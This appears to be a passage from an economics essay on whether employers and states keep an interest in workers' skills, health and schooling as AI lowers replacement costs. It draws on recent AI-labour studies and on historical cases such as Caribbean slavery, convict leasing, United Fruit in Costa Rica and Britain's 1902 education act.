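Firms earn about the same profits in the high-learning and low-learning states, so nearly all the loss from poor learning falls on workers. Employers might therefore have little financial reason to leave the low-learning state, even if they could all agree to. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing spending on new tasks at the same rate. A tax on all AI would also discourage managers from using it to create work that people can learn from.

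A firm can also let its existing workers' skills decline. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a manager who decides how much a worker uses AI. Skill settles at the worker's full potential multiplied by 1 − *u*, where *u* is the share of the work done with AI. In the case where AI helps skilled and unskilled workers equally, output is

$$S + \alpha u - \gamma u^2$$

*S* is the worker's current skill, *α* is how much the AI adds, and *γ* is how quickly each further use of it becomes less helpful. The table uses invented values, with *α* and *γ* both at 100 and skill adjusting at 30% a year. The worker produces 100 without AI.

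| Manager's discount rate | Share of work done with AI | Output at first | Output once skill has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 12.5% | 110.9 | 98.4 |
| 30% a year | 25% | 118.8 | 93.8 |

Both managers foresee the decline and accept it, because the early gains are worth more to them than the later losses. The impatient manager does more damage. The worker may have decades left to work and will take the weaker skills to the next job, where they no longer affect the current employer. With a more powerful AI (an *α* above 150 would be enough in both rows), output would stay above 100, so a loss of skill doesn't always make a firm less productive.

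Some experiments support the assumption that people learn less when AI does the work. Caosun and Aral cite Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that people who delegated coding tasks to AI learned the least. Those who stayed mentally engaged did better, but still learned less than people without AI. Caosun and Aral also cite a study in which students who had used ChatGPT remembered significantly less after 45 days. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) warns that current productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI existed. If so, a firm could be using up skill without seeing any sign of it in its output.

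Workers may overuse AI even when they make the choice themselves. In the model in *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026), AI improves by learning from what people do, but workers who rely on it mostly give it back its own answers. No worker is personally worse off for degrading the shared data. When all new workers start with little skill, they use AI at an average intensity of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a planner looking after everyone would choose 0.39. The planner's choice raises welfare by 11.8% in the long run, but by only 0.3% once Cai counts the output lost while people rebuild their skills.

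Cai's argument depends on AI continuing to need fresh human data. Cai accepts that the argument is weaker where a computer can check the answer, as in formal mathematics, because AI can then learn from its own attempts. If AI learned that way in most jobs, its need for human data would no longer be a reason to keep people skilled, although workers might still be worse off if they became less skilled.

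### Hiring of young workers since 2022

If firms have less reason to train people, we might expect them to hire fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for this in payroll records from ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers a month. It divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. The gap had been 15% in data up to July 2025.

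Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Firms mainly hired fewer young people and did not lose or dismiss more of them. This fits the training example, because a firm has already paid to train its current staff and can save on training only by hiring fewer newcomers.

Employment fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude model to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This fits the distinction between substitutes and complements, though how people use one company's model is a rough measure of AI's effect on a job.

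Starting pay for young people showed no clear link with exposure to AI. If they were accepting lower wages to make up for the loss of junior work, we might expect pay to have fallen in the exposed jobs. But the data exclude bonuses, and employers can be slow to change salaries.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, but they explain little of the hiring gap. After allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still falls by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap also remains without technology firms and computer jobs, so neither the end of a technology hiring boom nor a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive fully explains it.

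Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation because it can make young people harder to train. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. In the payroll data, however, allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15.

Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap shrinks to 9 points. In another sample it shrinks to 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would explain part of the gap without AI. But AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

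The timing also does not fit neatly with AI as the cause, because exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and had begun losing ground before ChatGPT was released. About 13 points of the roughly 30-point fall since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. The other 17 points took young workers' relative position below its 2018 and 2019 level, and it kept falling for more than three years.

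Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP payroll data but only 2 in the government's nationwide American Community Survey, where the true gap could be zero. The ADP sample has more large firms and more exposed jobs than the country as a whole, so the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to all young Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect. There is strong evidence that these employers cut back on beginners in exposed jobs, but how much of the cut was due to AI is uncertain.

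Hiring is also only an indirect measure of training, because payroll records don't include training budgets. A firm that hires half as many juniors may spend less on training overall but more on each person.

### Skills that become more valuable

Some employers have responded to AI by training people for different work. IKEA introduced a customer-service chatbot in 2021, and within two years it was handling about 47% of inquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-center workers to give interior design advice remotely, which brought in about €1.3 billion in revenue. In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) uses this case to argue that some human skills gain value as AI gets cheaper.

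Wong argues that AI learns from records, while some skills come from being in a situation, as when a teacher senses that a student has given up. As AI makes other work cheap, people spend more of their money on work that needs such skills. The supply of people with these skills is limited, so their pay rises. Wong compares this to a long-running trend in which the prices of health care, education and personal services have risen faster than those of consumer goods.

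Wong expects these skills to stay out of AI's reach, which is less certain. One experiment supports this view: consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than those working without it to solve a problem that required interpreting an interview alongside company data. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the result can't establish a permanent limit. Employers can also record many more conversations between teachers and students or designers and customers, and AI could learn from those.

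Even if Wong is right, employers won't necessarily pay for the training. A good teacher's skill with students is useful at any school, so Becker's problem applies here too. Schools would help teachers develop that skill only if they could keep part of the gain or if someone else covered the cost.

Workers might also do well in an economy that rewards skill less. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate what happens if AI makes jobs easier as well as automating some tasks. In their middle scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of high to low wages (90th to 10th percentile) falls by 24%, because less skilled people can do jobs that used to be closed to them. Workers build less skill, since they have less to gain from it, but are better off on average. That result depends heavily on people adopting AI easily. When the estimates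 include adoption costs, which are highest for less skilled workers, the average wage gain shrinks to 0.3%.

AI may also make teaching cheaper. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students learned more, in less time, with a well-designed AI tutor than in an active classroom. The tutor made them work through the reasoning themselves. The researchers tested them straight after the lessons, so we don't know how much they remembered later or how well they could work without the tutor. The paper also describes a worry in medicine about "never-skilling", in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never learn to do the task themselves.

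If a tutor like this halved the cost of the $30,000 course, the firm in the earlier example would start training people again. Its expected return of $23,300 would exceed the $15,000 cost, and the firm would keep paying for training until the yearly risk of automation reached about 43%.

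## Workers' health when replacements were cheap and when they were costly

When a trained worker dies, falls seriously ill or quits, the employer has to find and train a replacement and get by with less output in the meantime. The total expense, including the lost output, is the worker's replacement cost. Avoiding it gives the employer a reason to protect workers' health even if healthier workers get no more done in a day.

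Suppose a treatment costs *m* dollars a year per worker and lowers the yearly chance of losing the worker by Δ. If replacing the worker costs *R*, the treatment pays for itself when

$$\Delta \cdot R > m$$

A treatment that costs $1,000 a year and cuts the chance of losing a worker from 10% to 5% is worth buying for an employer if the cost of replacing the worker, *R*, is above $20,000. The South African coal company, which paid about $55,000 to replace even an unskilled miner, would buy it. A company that could replace the miner for $10,000 would not, although the treatment would do the miner just as much good.

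Researchers can't easily vary *R* in an experiment, so most of the evidence comes from times and places where *R* was very low or changed.

### Enslaved people in the British Caribbean

A slaveholder who worked someone to death lost roughly what it cost to buy another person and get them used to the work. Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy* reports that before the 1760s, owners generally found it cheaper to buy replacements than to look after the people they already held. One in three new arrivals died within three years.

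Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 but kept slavery until 1834. Owners could still buy people from one another, but no new captives arrived to make up for deaths. Thierens (2009), in *History This Week*, writes that many people expected owners to be "moved by necessity" to treat the enslaved better. Some planters insisted that they were doing so. Abolitionists disagreed, and by 1815 they were pushing for a compulsory register of enslaved people so that they could check the planters' claims.

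The ban on the slave trade did not bring the improvements that the antislavery movement had expected, according to *Amelioration*, an encyclopedia entry. The enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from about 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834. That fall is hard to reconcile with a large improvement in treatment. It doesn't by itself prove that treatment got worse, because deaths had already outnumbered births in most colonies before 1807, and new captives had made up the difference.

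There is little direct evidence on workloads, diet or punishment, so historians rely heavily on population records. The Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* describes one view that material conditions in Jamaica had been getting worse for several years before the revolt of 1831 and 1832. Sugar prices were falling, which made each person's labor less profitable, and emancipation seemed close. An owner who expected to lose everyone's labor in a few years had little financial reason to keep people healthy for longer than that. These pressures could have canceled out the effect of a higher replacement cost, so it is hard to isolate that effect in the years after 1807.

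Joseph Foster Barham II, who owned a Jamaican sugar estate called Mesopotamia, was appalled by the slave trade and stopped buying new captives in 1792, fifteen years before Britain banned it. The historian Simon Smith and the economist Martin Forster used the estate's records, which cover 1,099 enslaved people between 1762 and 1832, to estimate how long people survived. In *Research Sketch*, Smith reports that women who arrived on the estate after 1792 had a 55% to 75% higher risk of death than those who arrived before.

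This is probably because the estate sent more women to work in the cane fields once it stopped buying people. Forster and Smith, in *Surviving slavery*, found no such rise in risk for men. They also estimated that continuous field work shortened survival by about 30% compared with never doing it. The estimate accounts for the estate moving people to lighter work when their health failed, which would otherwise have made field work look safer than it was.

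This evidence comes from one estate with an unusual owner, and other changes in how he ran it may have mattered. But it suggests that the replacement-cost argument is incomplete. When workers become scarce, an employer has more reason to keep each one alive, but also more reason to demand extra work from them. The women at Mesopotamia could not refuse field work or leave for another employer, so the estate could respond to scarcity by making them work harder.

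Owners could want enslaved people to live long enough to be profitable and still treat them with extreme cruelty. They whipped people to make them work, held them captive for life and could sell them away from their families.

### Convict leasing in the American South

The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, made an exception for people convicted of crimes. Southern states used this exception to rent out prisoners, most of them Black, to coal mines, railroad builders and plantations. *Convict Leasing in the South*, from Who Built America?, explains that if a prisoner died, the business rented another. Because the business did not own the prisoner, it lost far less than a slaveholder would have.

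Brinkley (1999), reviewing Matthew Mancini's *One Dies, Get Another*, explains that if an asset costs nothing to replace, money spent maintaining it only lowers profits. Discussing Alabama, Brinkley reports that leased convicts died at about ten times the rate of prisoners in states without leasing. In 1873, a quarter of all Black leased convicts died.

Cheap replacement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Mining and railroad building were dangerous for free workers too, and prisoners in other states may have had safer work. Comparing the convicts with free miners in the same pits would be more informative. Convicts also lacked legal protection. In Arkansas, which had an especially brutal system, no state official had the power to oversee their treatment. Still, the deaths show how little an employer might spend on keeping people alive when it can replace them for almost nothing and nobody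 else steps in.

Convicts eventually became expensive. Political reforms made the contracts more competitive, and businesses bid against each other until a convict cost about as much as a free worker. Leasing was then no longer profitable, and states instead put prisoners to work on public chain gangs, where Brinkley writes that their lives remained short and brutal.

A higher rent would not have given a business much more reason to keep a convict alive, because the business stopped paying for a convict who died when it started paying for the next one. A death therefore cost about the same whether the rent was high or low, so replacing a convict could be cheap even when the rent was high. The business still wanted convicts who were fit enough to work that day, but it had little financial reason to care whether they survived the year.

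Cheap replacements also hurt free workers. In Tennessee, miners' pay fell from $1.25 per ton of coal to $0.50 wherever mines used convicts. The Tennessee Coal, Iron, and Railway Company admitted that it used convicts mainly to break strikes and weaken unions.

### A banana company whose workers could leave

The United Fruit Company, an American firm that grew bananas in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984, employed free workers who often left. In the company's medical report for 1923, a superintendent estimated that laborers in one division stayed less than two months on average. Many could earn good money picking coffee at harvest time.

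United Fruit spent heavily on these workers. It ran three hospitals in Costa Rica by 1942 and had built 62 primary schools by 1955. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020), in *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development*, found that the company spent 23% more per student than the government did between 1947 and 1963. Between 1907 and 1917, its hospitals spent more than twice as much per patient on employees and their families as on outsiders. Workers paid part of the cost of health care through a 2% deduction from their pay.

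Some of this spending protected workers' productivity. About 5,000 people had died building the railroad to the Caribbean coast, and malaria and yellow fever threatened the plantations. Productivity is a weaker explanation for the schools, since educating laborers' children didn't help the laborers pick more bananas. According to its own reports, the company also wanted to keep its workers. In the 1925 report, it urged managers to provide gardens, schools and entertainment for families and to "take an interest in our people if we may hope to retain their services." Spending rose in the mid-1920s, and in 1929 a farm superintendent wrote that the labor shortages of earlier years had stopped.

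The published paper, *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022), compares households on either side of the company's old border to find out whether people benefited. In 1904 the government redrew part of this border along a river and some existing plots, so the land on both sides was much the same. In the 2020 version, households on the company's side were 29% less likely to be poor in 1973, judged by their housing, sanitation, schooling and ability to support themselves. The gap had closed by only 56% four decades later.

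Several other explanations don't fit well. Méndez and Van Patten's *Supplement to “Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development”* (2022) shows that people who moved to United Fruit's regions had less education and property than other migrants, so the company wasn't simply attracting better-off families. Local government spending per person was about the same as in other rural areas. Unions were weak. One formed in 1949 had only 104 members by 1952, and a strike in 1953 collapsed without winning anything.

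If the replacement-cost argument is right, the company should have spent more where workers had better alternatives. Méndez and Van Patten conclude that its investment did rise with workers' mobility, but the evidence in the 2020 version of their paper is indirect. The company's spending figures were not detailed enough to compare one place with another, so Méndez and Van Patten used poverty in 2000 and 2011, long after the company had left.

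Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten measured workers' alternatives by each district's closeness to land with the right slope, temperature and elevation for coffee. Each extra percentage point on this measure was associated with a 2.8-point lower chance of being poor, compared with an average chance of 39%. This fits the idea that United Fruit had to offer more where workers could easily leave for coffee farms. But living near good coffee land could also have made people better off after 1984, regardless of what the company had spent there. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten call the calculation "heroic" and treat the result as suggestive.

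The experience of Black Costa Ricans also fits this explanation. Most lived near the Caribbean coast, and restrictions on their movement kept them from going to the Pacific side for work. In 2000 and 2011, households on the company's side of the border had about 0.21 fewer unmet basic needs than households on the other side. For households with a Black member, the difference was about 0.04. Discrimination within the company or after it left could also explain this smaller difference.

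Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten also built a model of the Costa Rican economy, in which the company raised the country's overall welfare by 2.9%. If workers had been half as mobile, the company would have lowered welfare by 6%. In the model, a company keeps wages low and provides schools and hospitals instead when it is the only local employer, but pays mostly in cash when it has to compete locally. Generous care therefore doesn't necessarily mean that workers were well compensated overall.

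United Fruit and Mesopotamia both needed to keep their workers, but only United Fruit's workers could leave. High replacement costs seem to protect workers' health more reliably when the workers can quit.

### Health spending when workers change jobs

Modern workers can usually quit, but this creates another problem. If they leave soon after a course of treatment, their next employer gets much of the benefit. Fang and Gavazza (2011), in *Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Employment-Based Health Insurance System*, apply Acemoglu and Pischke's theory of training to health. In their model, a worker and an employer decide together how much to spend on the worker's health. They value a treatment at

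$$(1-s)\,\Delta f + s\,\Delta v$$

where *s* is the chance that the worker leaves, Δ*f* is the extra output from better health and Δ*v* is the extra pay that the worker could get elsewhere. Other employers don't pay for the full value of good health, so Δ*v* is smaller than Δ*f*.

Suppose a treatment raises a worker's output next year by $1,000 but raises the wage that another firm would offer by only $400. If the worker has a 10% chance of leaving, the treatment is worth $940 to the worker and the firm together. If the chance is 50%, it is worth $700. If the treatment costs $800, they buy it only in the first case. The worker would be just as productive at the next firm, so the treatment adds $1,000 of output either way. A government that pays for the treatment doesn't lose that return when the worker changes jobs.

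Fang and Gavazza tested this with US surveys of medical spending from 1996 to 2006. The people who stay longest in a job may differ from others in many ways, and illness can itself make people leave or stay, so Fang and Gavazza used differences in job tenure caused by business closures in people's industry and region. They estimate that when people have been in their job 10% longer, they spend 5% to 8% more on medical care each year.

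Among retired people, by contrast, those who had stayed longer in their main job spent less on medical care, which suggests that neglected health problems became expensive later. Fang and Gavazza roughly estimate that an extra dollar of care during working life saves about $2.80 in retirement. The estimate doesn't adjust for inflation in medical prices, the delay before the savings arrive, or differences in how long people live.

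The size of the effect is uncertain. A simple comparison of workers, without using the closures, shows spending only about 0.3% higher for a 10% longer stay. The larger estimates are right only if closures affect medical spending solely through how long people stay, or expect to stay, in a job. But closures might also push struggling employers in the same industry to offer worse insurance. Fang and Gavazza's earlier working paper found that employers in industries with high turnover paid a smaller part of the premium and that their workers got less preventive care, though these industries may also differ in other ways, including wages.

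Turnover and replacement cost are different but related. A firm that can replace workers cheaply has less reason to keep them, so it tends to have more turnover, which makes looking after their long-term health a worse investment. The employer gets none of the savings from workers' better health after they retire.

### Trials of workplace wellness programs

In 2018 more than four in five large American firms offered a wellness program, according to J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States*. These programs usually include health screenings and classes on exercise, diet or stress. They once looked like a good investment. *Outcomes and Utilization of a Low Intensity Workplace Weight Loss Program* cites a 2010 analysis of earlier studies, which found that each dollar spent saved $3.27 in medical costs and $2.73 in absence costs.

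Two large randomized trials have since found almost no return. The first, *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2018), studied nearly 5,000 employees of the University of Illinois. It offered 3,300 of them screenings, classes, paid time off to attend and, in most cases, cash rewards, while the rest were not eligible. After more than two years, the program had increased the number of people screened but had no clear effect on medical spending, productivity or how healthy people felt, according to NBER's *Illinois Workplace Wellness*. The results were precise enough to rule out 84% of earlier estimates for medical spending and absences.

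Reif, Chan and colleagues, in *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health, Health Beliefs* (2020), found no clear change in blood pressure, cholesterol, weight or diagnoses after two years. The wellness program did make people more likely to have a regular doctor (92% compared with 86%), which might help them later.

The second trial took place at BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores. *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) compared 20 randomly chosen sites that got a program with 140 that didn't. After 18 months, employees at the program's sites were 8 percentage points more likely to report regular exercise and 14 points more likely to report managing their weight. But the program had no clear effect on any of ten clinical measures, or on medical spending, absences, job performance or how long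 employees stayed. Results after three years were similar, according to MedCity News (2021).

Benefits could still appear later, but many of the workers would have left by then. According to HealthPayerIntelligence, Song and Baicker note that American workers stay with an employer for a median of 4.2 years. People also took little part in the BJ's program, completing an average of 1.3 of its eight modules in the first 18 months of the trial.

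The programs in these trials did little to make workers healthier, so the trials couldn't measure what employers gain when workers' health improves. The programs offered things like cooking classes, whereas the South African coal company paid for a drug that kept people alive.

The Illinois trial also found that employees who chose to take part already had lower medical costs than those who didn't. Earlier studies that only compared the two groups could have mistaken this difference for a benefit of the program. The finding also suggests that a firm can save money without improving anyone's health if its wellness program helps it recruit and keep healthy people. Where replacements are cheap, an employer can get a healthy workforce this way instead of treating sick employees.

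### What AI does to replacement cost

Before AI, employers had a limited economic interest in their workers' health. It was strongest where an illness was common and treatable, workers were expensive to replace, and they were likely to stay if the employer treated them well. The coal company and United Fruit's plantations came close to meeting these conditions. A typical American employer in the 2010s had much less to gain from improving its workers' health, because most were already healthy and many would leave within a few years. It might still offer good insurance, but more to compete for workers than to profit from their better health.

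AI could weaken this interest before it replaces anyone. Suppose a firm spends $8,000 to recruit a new employee, who then produces $20,000 less than an experienced one while learning the job. *R* is $28,000, so the treatment in the first example saves the firm $1,400 a year and is worth its $1,000 cost. If an AI assistant halves the loss during learning, *R* falls to $18,000 and the treatment saves only $900 a year, so the firm stops paying for it even though a person still does the job.

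Short absences could become cheaper too. If a sick day costs a firm $400 in lost work, and software can keep three-quarters of that work going, the day would cost $100. The firm then has less reason to pay for flu vaccinations. This may not hold for a long illness, because decisions that need the absent person would pile up.

When a machine can do the whole job for less than the person's wage, the replacement cost can become negative. The firm then saves money when the worker leaves, so replacement cost alone gives it no reason to pay for treatment that would keep them. Obligations to the worker could change this. The coal company would still have to pay out when a miner died or left because of illness, even if a machine could do the mining. Such obligations protect people who already have jobs, but they also give firms a reason not to hire anyone new.

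AI could also make some people harder to replace. It may take years to replace an employee who understands how a company's automated systems fit together. If the fall in junior hiring means that firms train few beginners now, a whole occupation may be short of experienced workers in ten years. Employers would then have more reason to look after the ones they have, as long as machines still can't do the work.

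## Why states and elites paid for mass schooling and health

An employer who pays for a worker's schooling loses most of the benefit if the worker takes another job. James Kitson, an ironmaster in Leeds, made this complaint to a committee of the British Parliament in the late 1860s. If manufacturers set up schools, he said, "they would be doing it in order that others may reap the benefit."

Suppose schooling a child costs £10 and later adds £20 to the profits of whichever firm employs them. If a town has ten similar firms, a firm that pays for the schooling alone has a one-in-ten chance of getting the worker, so it expects only £2 back. If a tax makes all ten firms pay £1 each, each firm still expects £2 back. Employers can therefore have good reason to support a school tax even if none of them would open a school.

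Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*, argue that this reasoning helped end the rigid division between capitalists and workers in 19th-century Europe. In their account, capitalists protected their profits by supporting public schools, and educated workers eventually earned enough to own some capital themselves. Karl Marx had instead expected falling profits to make capitalists exploit workers harder, until the workers overthrew them.

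### Why factory owners wanted everyone to go to school

The argument assumes that machines and skill are complements, so a factory owner earns more from the same machines when workers can read a technical drawing. It also assumes that each extra pound spent on a child's schooling adds a little less skill than the one before, so it is worth spreading the money widely. Finally, it assumes that poor families can't borrow against a child's future wages, so most children would get too little schooling if their parents had to pay for it.

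In the model, output is

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} H^{1-\alpha}$$

where *K* is physical capital, *H* is the total skill of the workforce, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. The government taxes some of the country's savings to pay for schools, and the rest of the savings become capital.

In an invented example, *A* is 1, *α* is one half, and spending *e* on schools raises the workforce's skill from 1 to √(1 + *e*). The table shows how much school spending produces the most output.

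| Savings | Best spending on schools | Output without schools | Output with schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.22 |
| 20 | 6 | 4.47 | 6.09 |

When savings are 2, machines are so scarce that another machine adds more to output than a school would. When savings reach 8, capital owners do better if a quarter of savings goes to schools. They always receive half of output, so their income rises by 14% even after the tax that funds the schools. Workers receive the other half, so they want the same amount of schooling.

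Money raises total skill more when it is spread widely. Spending 2 across the whole population raises total skill to 1.73, but spending the same amount on a tenth of the population raises it to only 1.36. Manufacturers in England also wanted to school every child because they couldn't tell in advance which ones would make good foremen.

English history fits the model fairly well. In 1841 only about 5% of male workers and 2% of female workers had jobs that strictly required literacy, and the government had spent very little on teaching reading. Later in the century, industry needed more skill and faced more foreign competition. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, Britain led in only 10 of 90 classes of manufactures, and one judge reported that his colleagues blamed Britain's lack of industrial education. W. E. Forster, the politician behind the Education Act of 1870, warned Parliament that British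 industry would fall behind its foreign rivals unless the country quickly provided elementary schools. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to 25% in 1870 and 74% in 1900.

Other countries built schools without much pressure from industrialists. Prussia made schooling compulsory in the 18th century, long before it industrialized, mainly to unify the state, though it didn't enforce the law strictly. In the United States, local communities paid for schools. Galor and Moav point out that American capitalists had little reason to help, because educated workers could move to an employer in another county, which is Kitson's problem with counties in place of firms. Yet enrollment in American public secondary schools grew 70-fold between 1870 and 1950, far faster than the population, so many other people must have wanted schools.

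### The vote on England's 1902 education act

Galor and Moav tested their theory on the Balfour Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. If employers wanted skilled workers, members of Parliament (MPs) from counties with more skilled jobs should have been more likely to support the act. In the final vote, 221 MPs voted for it, 115 voted against and 226 abstained. The test covers 455 Liberal and Conservative MPs.

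The main estimate implies that if the share of people in skill-intensive jobs were 10 percentage points higher, an MP with a 50% chance of voting for the act would have about a 72% chance. The estimate, which adjusts for income differences between counties, is a coefficient of 5.73 from an ordered probit, a method that treats each vote as the result of a hidden score for how much the MP supports the act.

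The effect is smaller among MPs of the same party. When Galor and Moav also control for party, religion and whether the county was in Scotland or Wales, the coefficient falls to 2.62. The same MP's chance would then rise from 50% to only about 60%, and the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only three Conservatives voted against the act, so the differences within that party were almost entirely between MPs who supported it and those who abstained.

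Galor and Moav think skilled industry influenced the vote partly through MPs' party. For each extra percentage point of skill-intensive employment, a county's MP was about 1.7 percentage points more likely to be a Conservative, and Conservatives mostly backed the act. But voters and employers could have preferred Conservatives for reasons unrelated to schools. As a check, they tested whether the same employment figures predicted how MPs voted on an income tax bill that year, and found that they did not.

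The definition of skill-intensive work is a more serious problem, because it included shops, banks, insurance and the professions as well as engineering. Clerks and shopkeepers may have wanted secondary schools for their own children, whatever the local factory owners thought. So the vote is decent evidence that areas with more skilled jobs supported public schooling, but weaker evidence that capitalists were the ones pushing for it.

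### Why landowners gained less

If the theory is right, landowners should have been less keen on schools than industrialists were. Suppose a laborer produces £10 a year on a farm whether or not they can read, while a factory would pay a literate worker £15. A landowner who helps pay for the laborer's schooling then either loses the laborer to the factory or has to pay them more than their farm work is worth. Frederick II of Prussia worried about this in 1779, saying that country people who learned too much would "run off to the cities to become secretaries."

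Galor (2011) argues in *Inequality, Human Capital Formation and the Process of Development* that public schooling came later where a few people owned most of the land. He cites Easterly (2007), who estimated the effect of inequality using differences in which crops countries' land could grow, and found that inequality held back schooling.

But this pattern could instead have a political cause. The economic historians Engerman and Sokoloff argue that elites in very unequal societies restricted schooling and voting to keep power. Such elites might have opposed schools even where educated workers would have made them richer.

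Argentina fits the economic explanation better. In the 19th century many of its landowners wanted services that required educated workers, and the country built an extensive public school system before it had much manufacturing. Galor also expects landowners to become more willing to support schools as they invest in industry. An elite's attitude to schooling may therefore depend heavily on what its members own. People whose wealth is in data centers could have as little use for an educated population as large farm owners did, unless they also own businesses that need skilled people.

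### Schools and welfare as the price of avoiding revolt

Elites may also have helped people because they feared revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that 19th-century ruling elites gave more people the vote to prevent revolution.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that money alone would not have been enough. Suppose an elite facing a revolt promises every poor family £10 a year for life. Once the crowds go home and the danger passes, the elite can save money by breaking the promise. The crowds know this, so they have little reason to go home. If the elite gives them the vote instead, they can choose governments that will keep taxing the rich, which the elite would find much harder to undo. Acemoglu and Robinson expect redistribution and mass education to follow.

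Some evidence for this comes from 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany led to democratic reforms in neighboring Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

Galor and Moav object that schooling often spread before workers could vote. In England, more than half of children aged 5 to 14 were in primary school before the reform of 1884 gave working-class men a majority in all urban counties. In France, enrollment passed 50% before 1848, when nearly all men got the vote. Voters may have had more influence over who paid for schooling than over whether it spread. England abolished most elementary school fees only in 1891, seven years after the reform.

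This timing counts against the idea that working-class voters created mass schooling, but it doesn't rule out fear of revolt as a motive. A government could build schools to teach children obedience without giving anybody the vote. Galor and Moav themselves list social control and political stability among the reasons for early schooling, before industry needed skilled workers.

Fear of revolt probably explains pensions better than the demand for skill does, since a retired worker no longer adds to anyone's profits. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, writes that advanced economies built welfare states, including pensions, unemployment insurance and public health care, to head off the threat of socialist revolution. An elite could also have both motives for funding the same service, such as a public clinic that keeps workers fit and makes them less likely to riot.

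### States that needed soldiers

Governments have also wanted people who could fight. A conscript who can read can follow written orders and learn to use complicated weapons, and one who grew up healthy can march farther. Unlike an employer, a government at war can draw on everyone it has schooled, wherever they work.

Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019), in *Education and military rivalry*, used 150 years of data from European countries and postwar data from many more, and found that countries invested more in education when they faced military threats. Democracies invested less than other states on average, but they increased their investment more when threatened. These findings weaken the case that schooling expanded mainly because newly enfranchised voters wanted it.

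The causes are hard to separate. France, for example, expanded primary schooling in the 1880s, after Prussia defeated it at the Battle of Sedan in 1870. The defeat also brought down the emperor and led to a republic, so either the military threat or the change of government could explain the reforms.

Aghion and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of military threats on education by using conflicts that involved a country's neighbors. In an earlier draft, their main results held when they used rivalries in a country's neighborhood as an alternative measure. But in a stricter test in the *Education and Military Rivalry web appendix*, the neighbors' conflicts were poor predictors of a country's own rivalries, so that test can't establish cause and effect. A government that was already building a stronger state might have both opened schools and provoked conflicts with other countries.

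The European pattern may not apply elsewhere. *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity* (2020) argues that conflicts between states are closely linked to civil wars. A foreign threat can therefore set groups within a country against each other instead of giving them a shared reason to pay for schools.

In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue that military competition rewards whatever wins wars, so "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people" (quoted by Kulveit and colleagues). They think competition strongly influences how far states support human flourishing, and that a seemingly helpful technology can make people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage.

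When armies needed millions of capable soldiers, a state that neglected its people risked defeat. If autonomous weapons do most of the fighting, a state could gain more by moving money from schools to chips and drones. Competition between states might also speed up that shift. *Technological change and the international system* reports that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more rivals. A military would still have a reason to train any engineers it needed, but they might be only a small part of the population.

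### When capital can buy labor

The agreement between capital owners and workers over schools can break down if machines do people's work. We can extend the example with savings of 8 by letting owners buy machine labor as well as ordinary capital. Each unit of savings buys 0.4 units of labor that is as good as an unschooled person's. Owners keep all the income from machine labor, and workers own nothing.

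| | Spending on schools | Output | Owners' income | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine labor | 2 | 3.22 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Machine labor, no schools | 0 | 3.32 | 2.53 | 0.79 |
| Machine labor, some schools | 0.56 | 3.34 | 2.35 | 0.99 |

Before machine labor, schools raised capital owners' income because skilled people made their capital more productive. With machine labor, owners can buy as much labor as they want at a fixed price, so the return on their savings no longer depends on people's skill, and a school tax only leaves them with less to invest.

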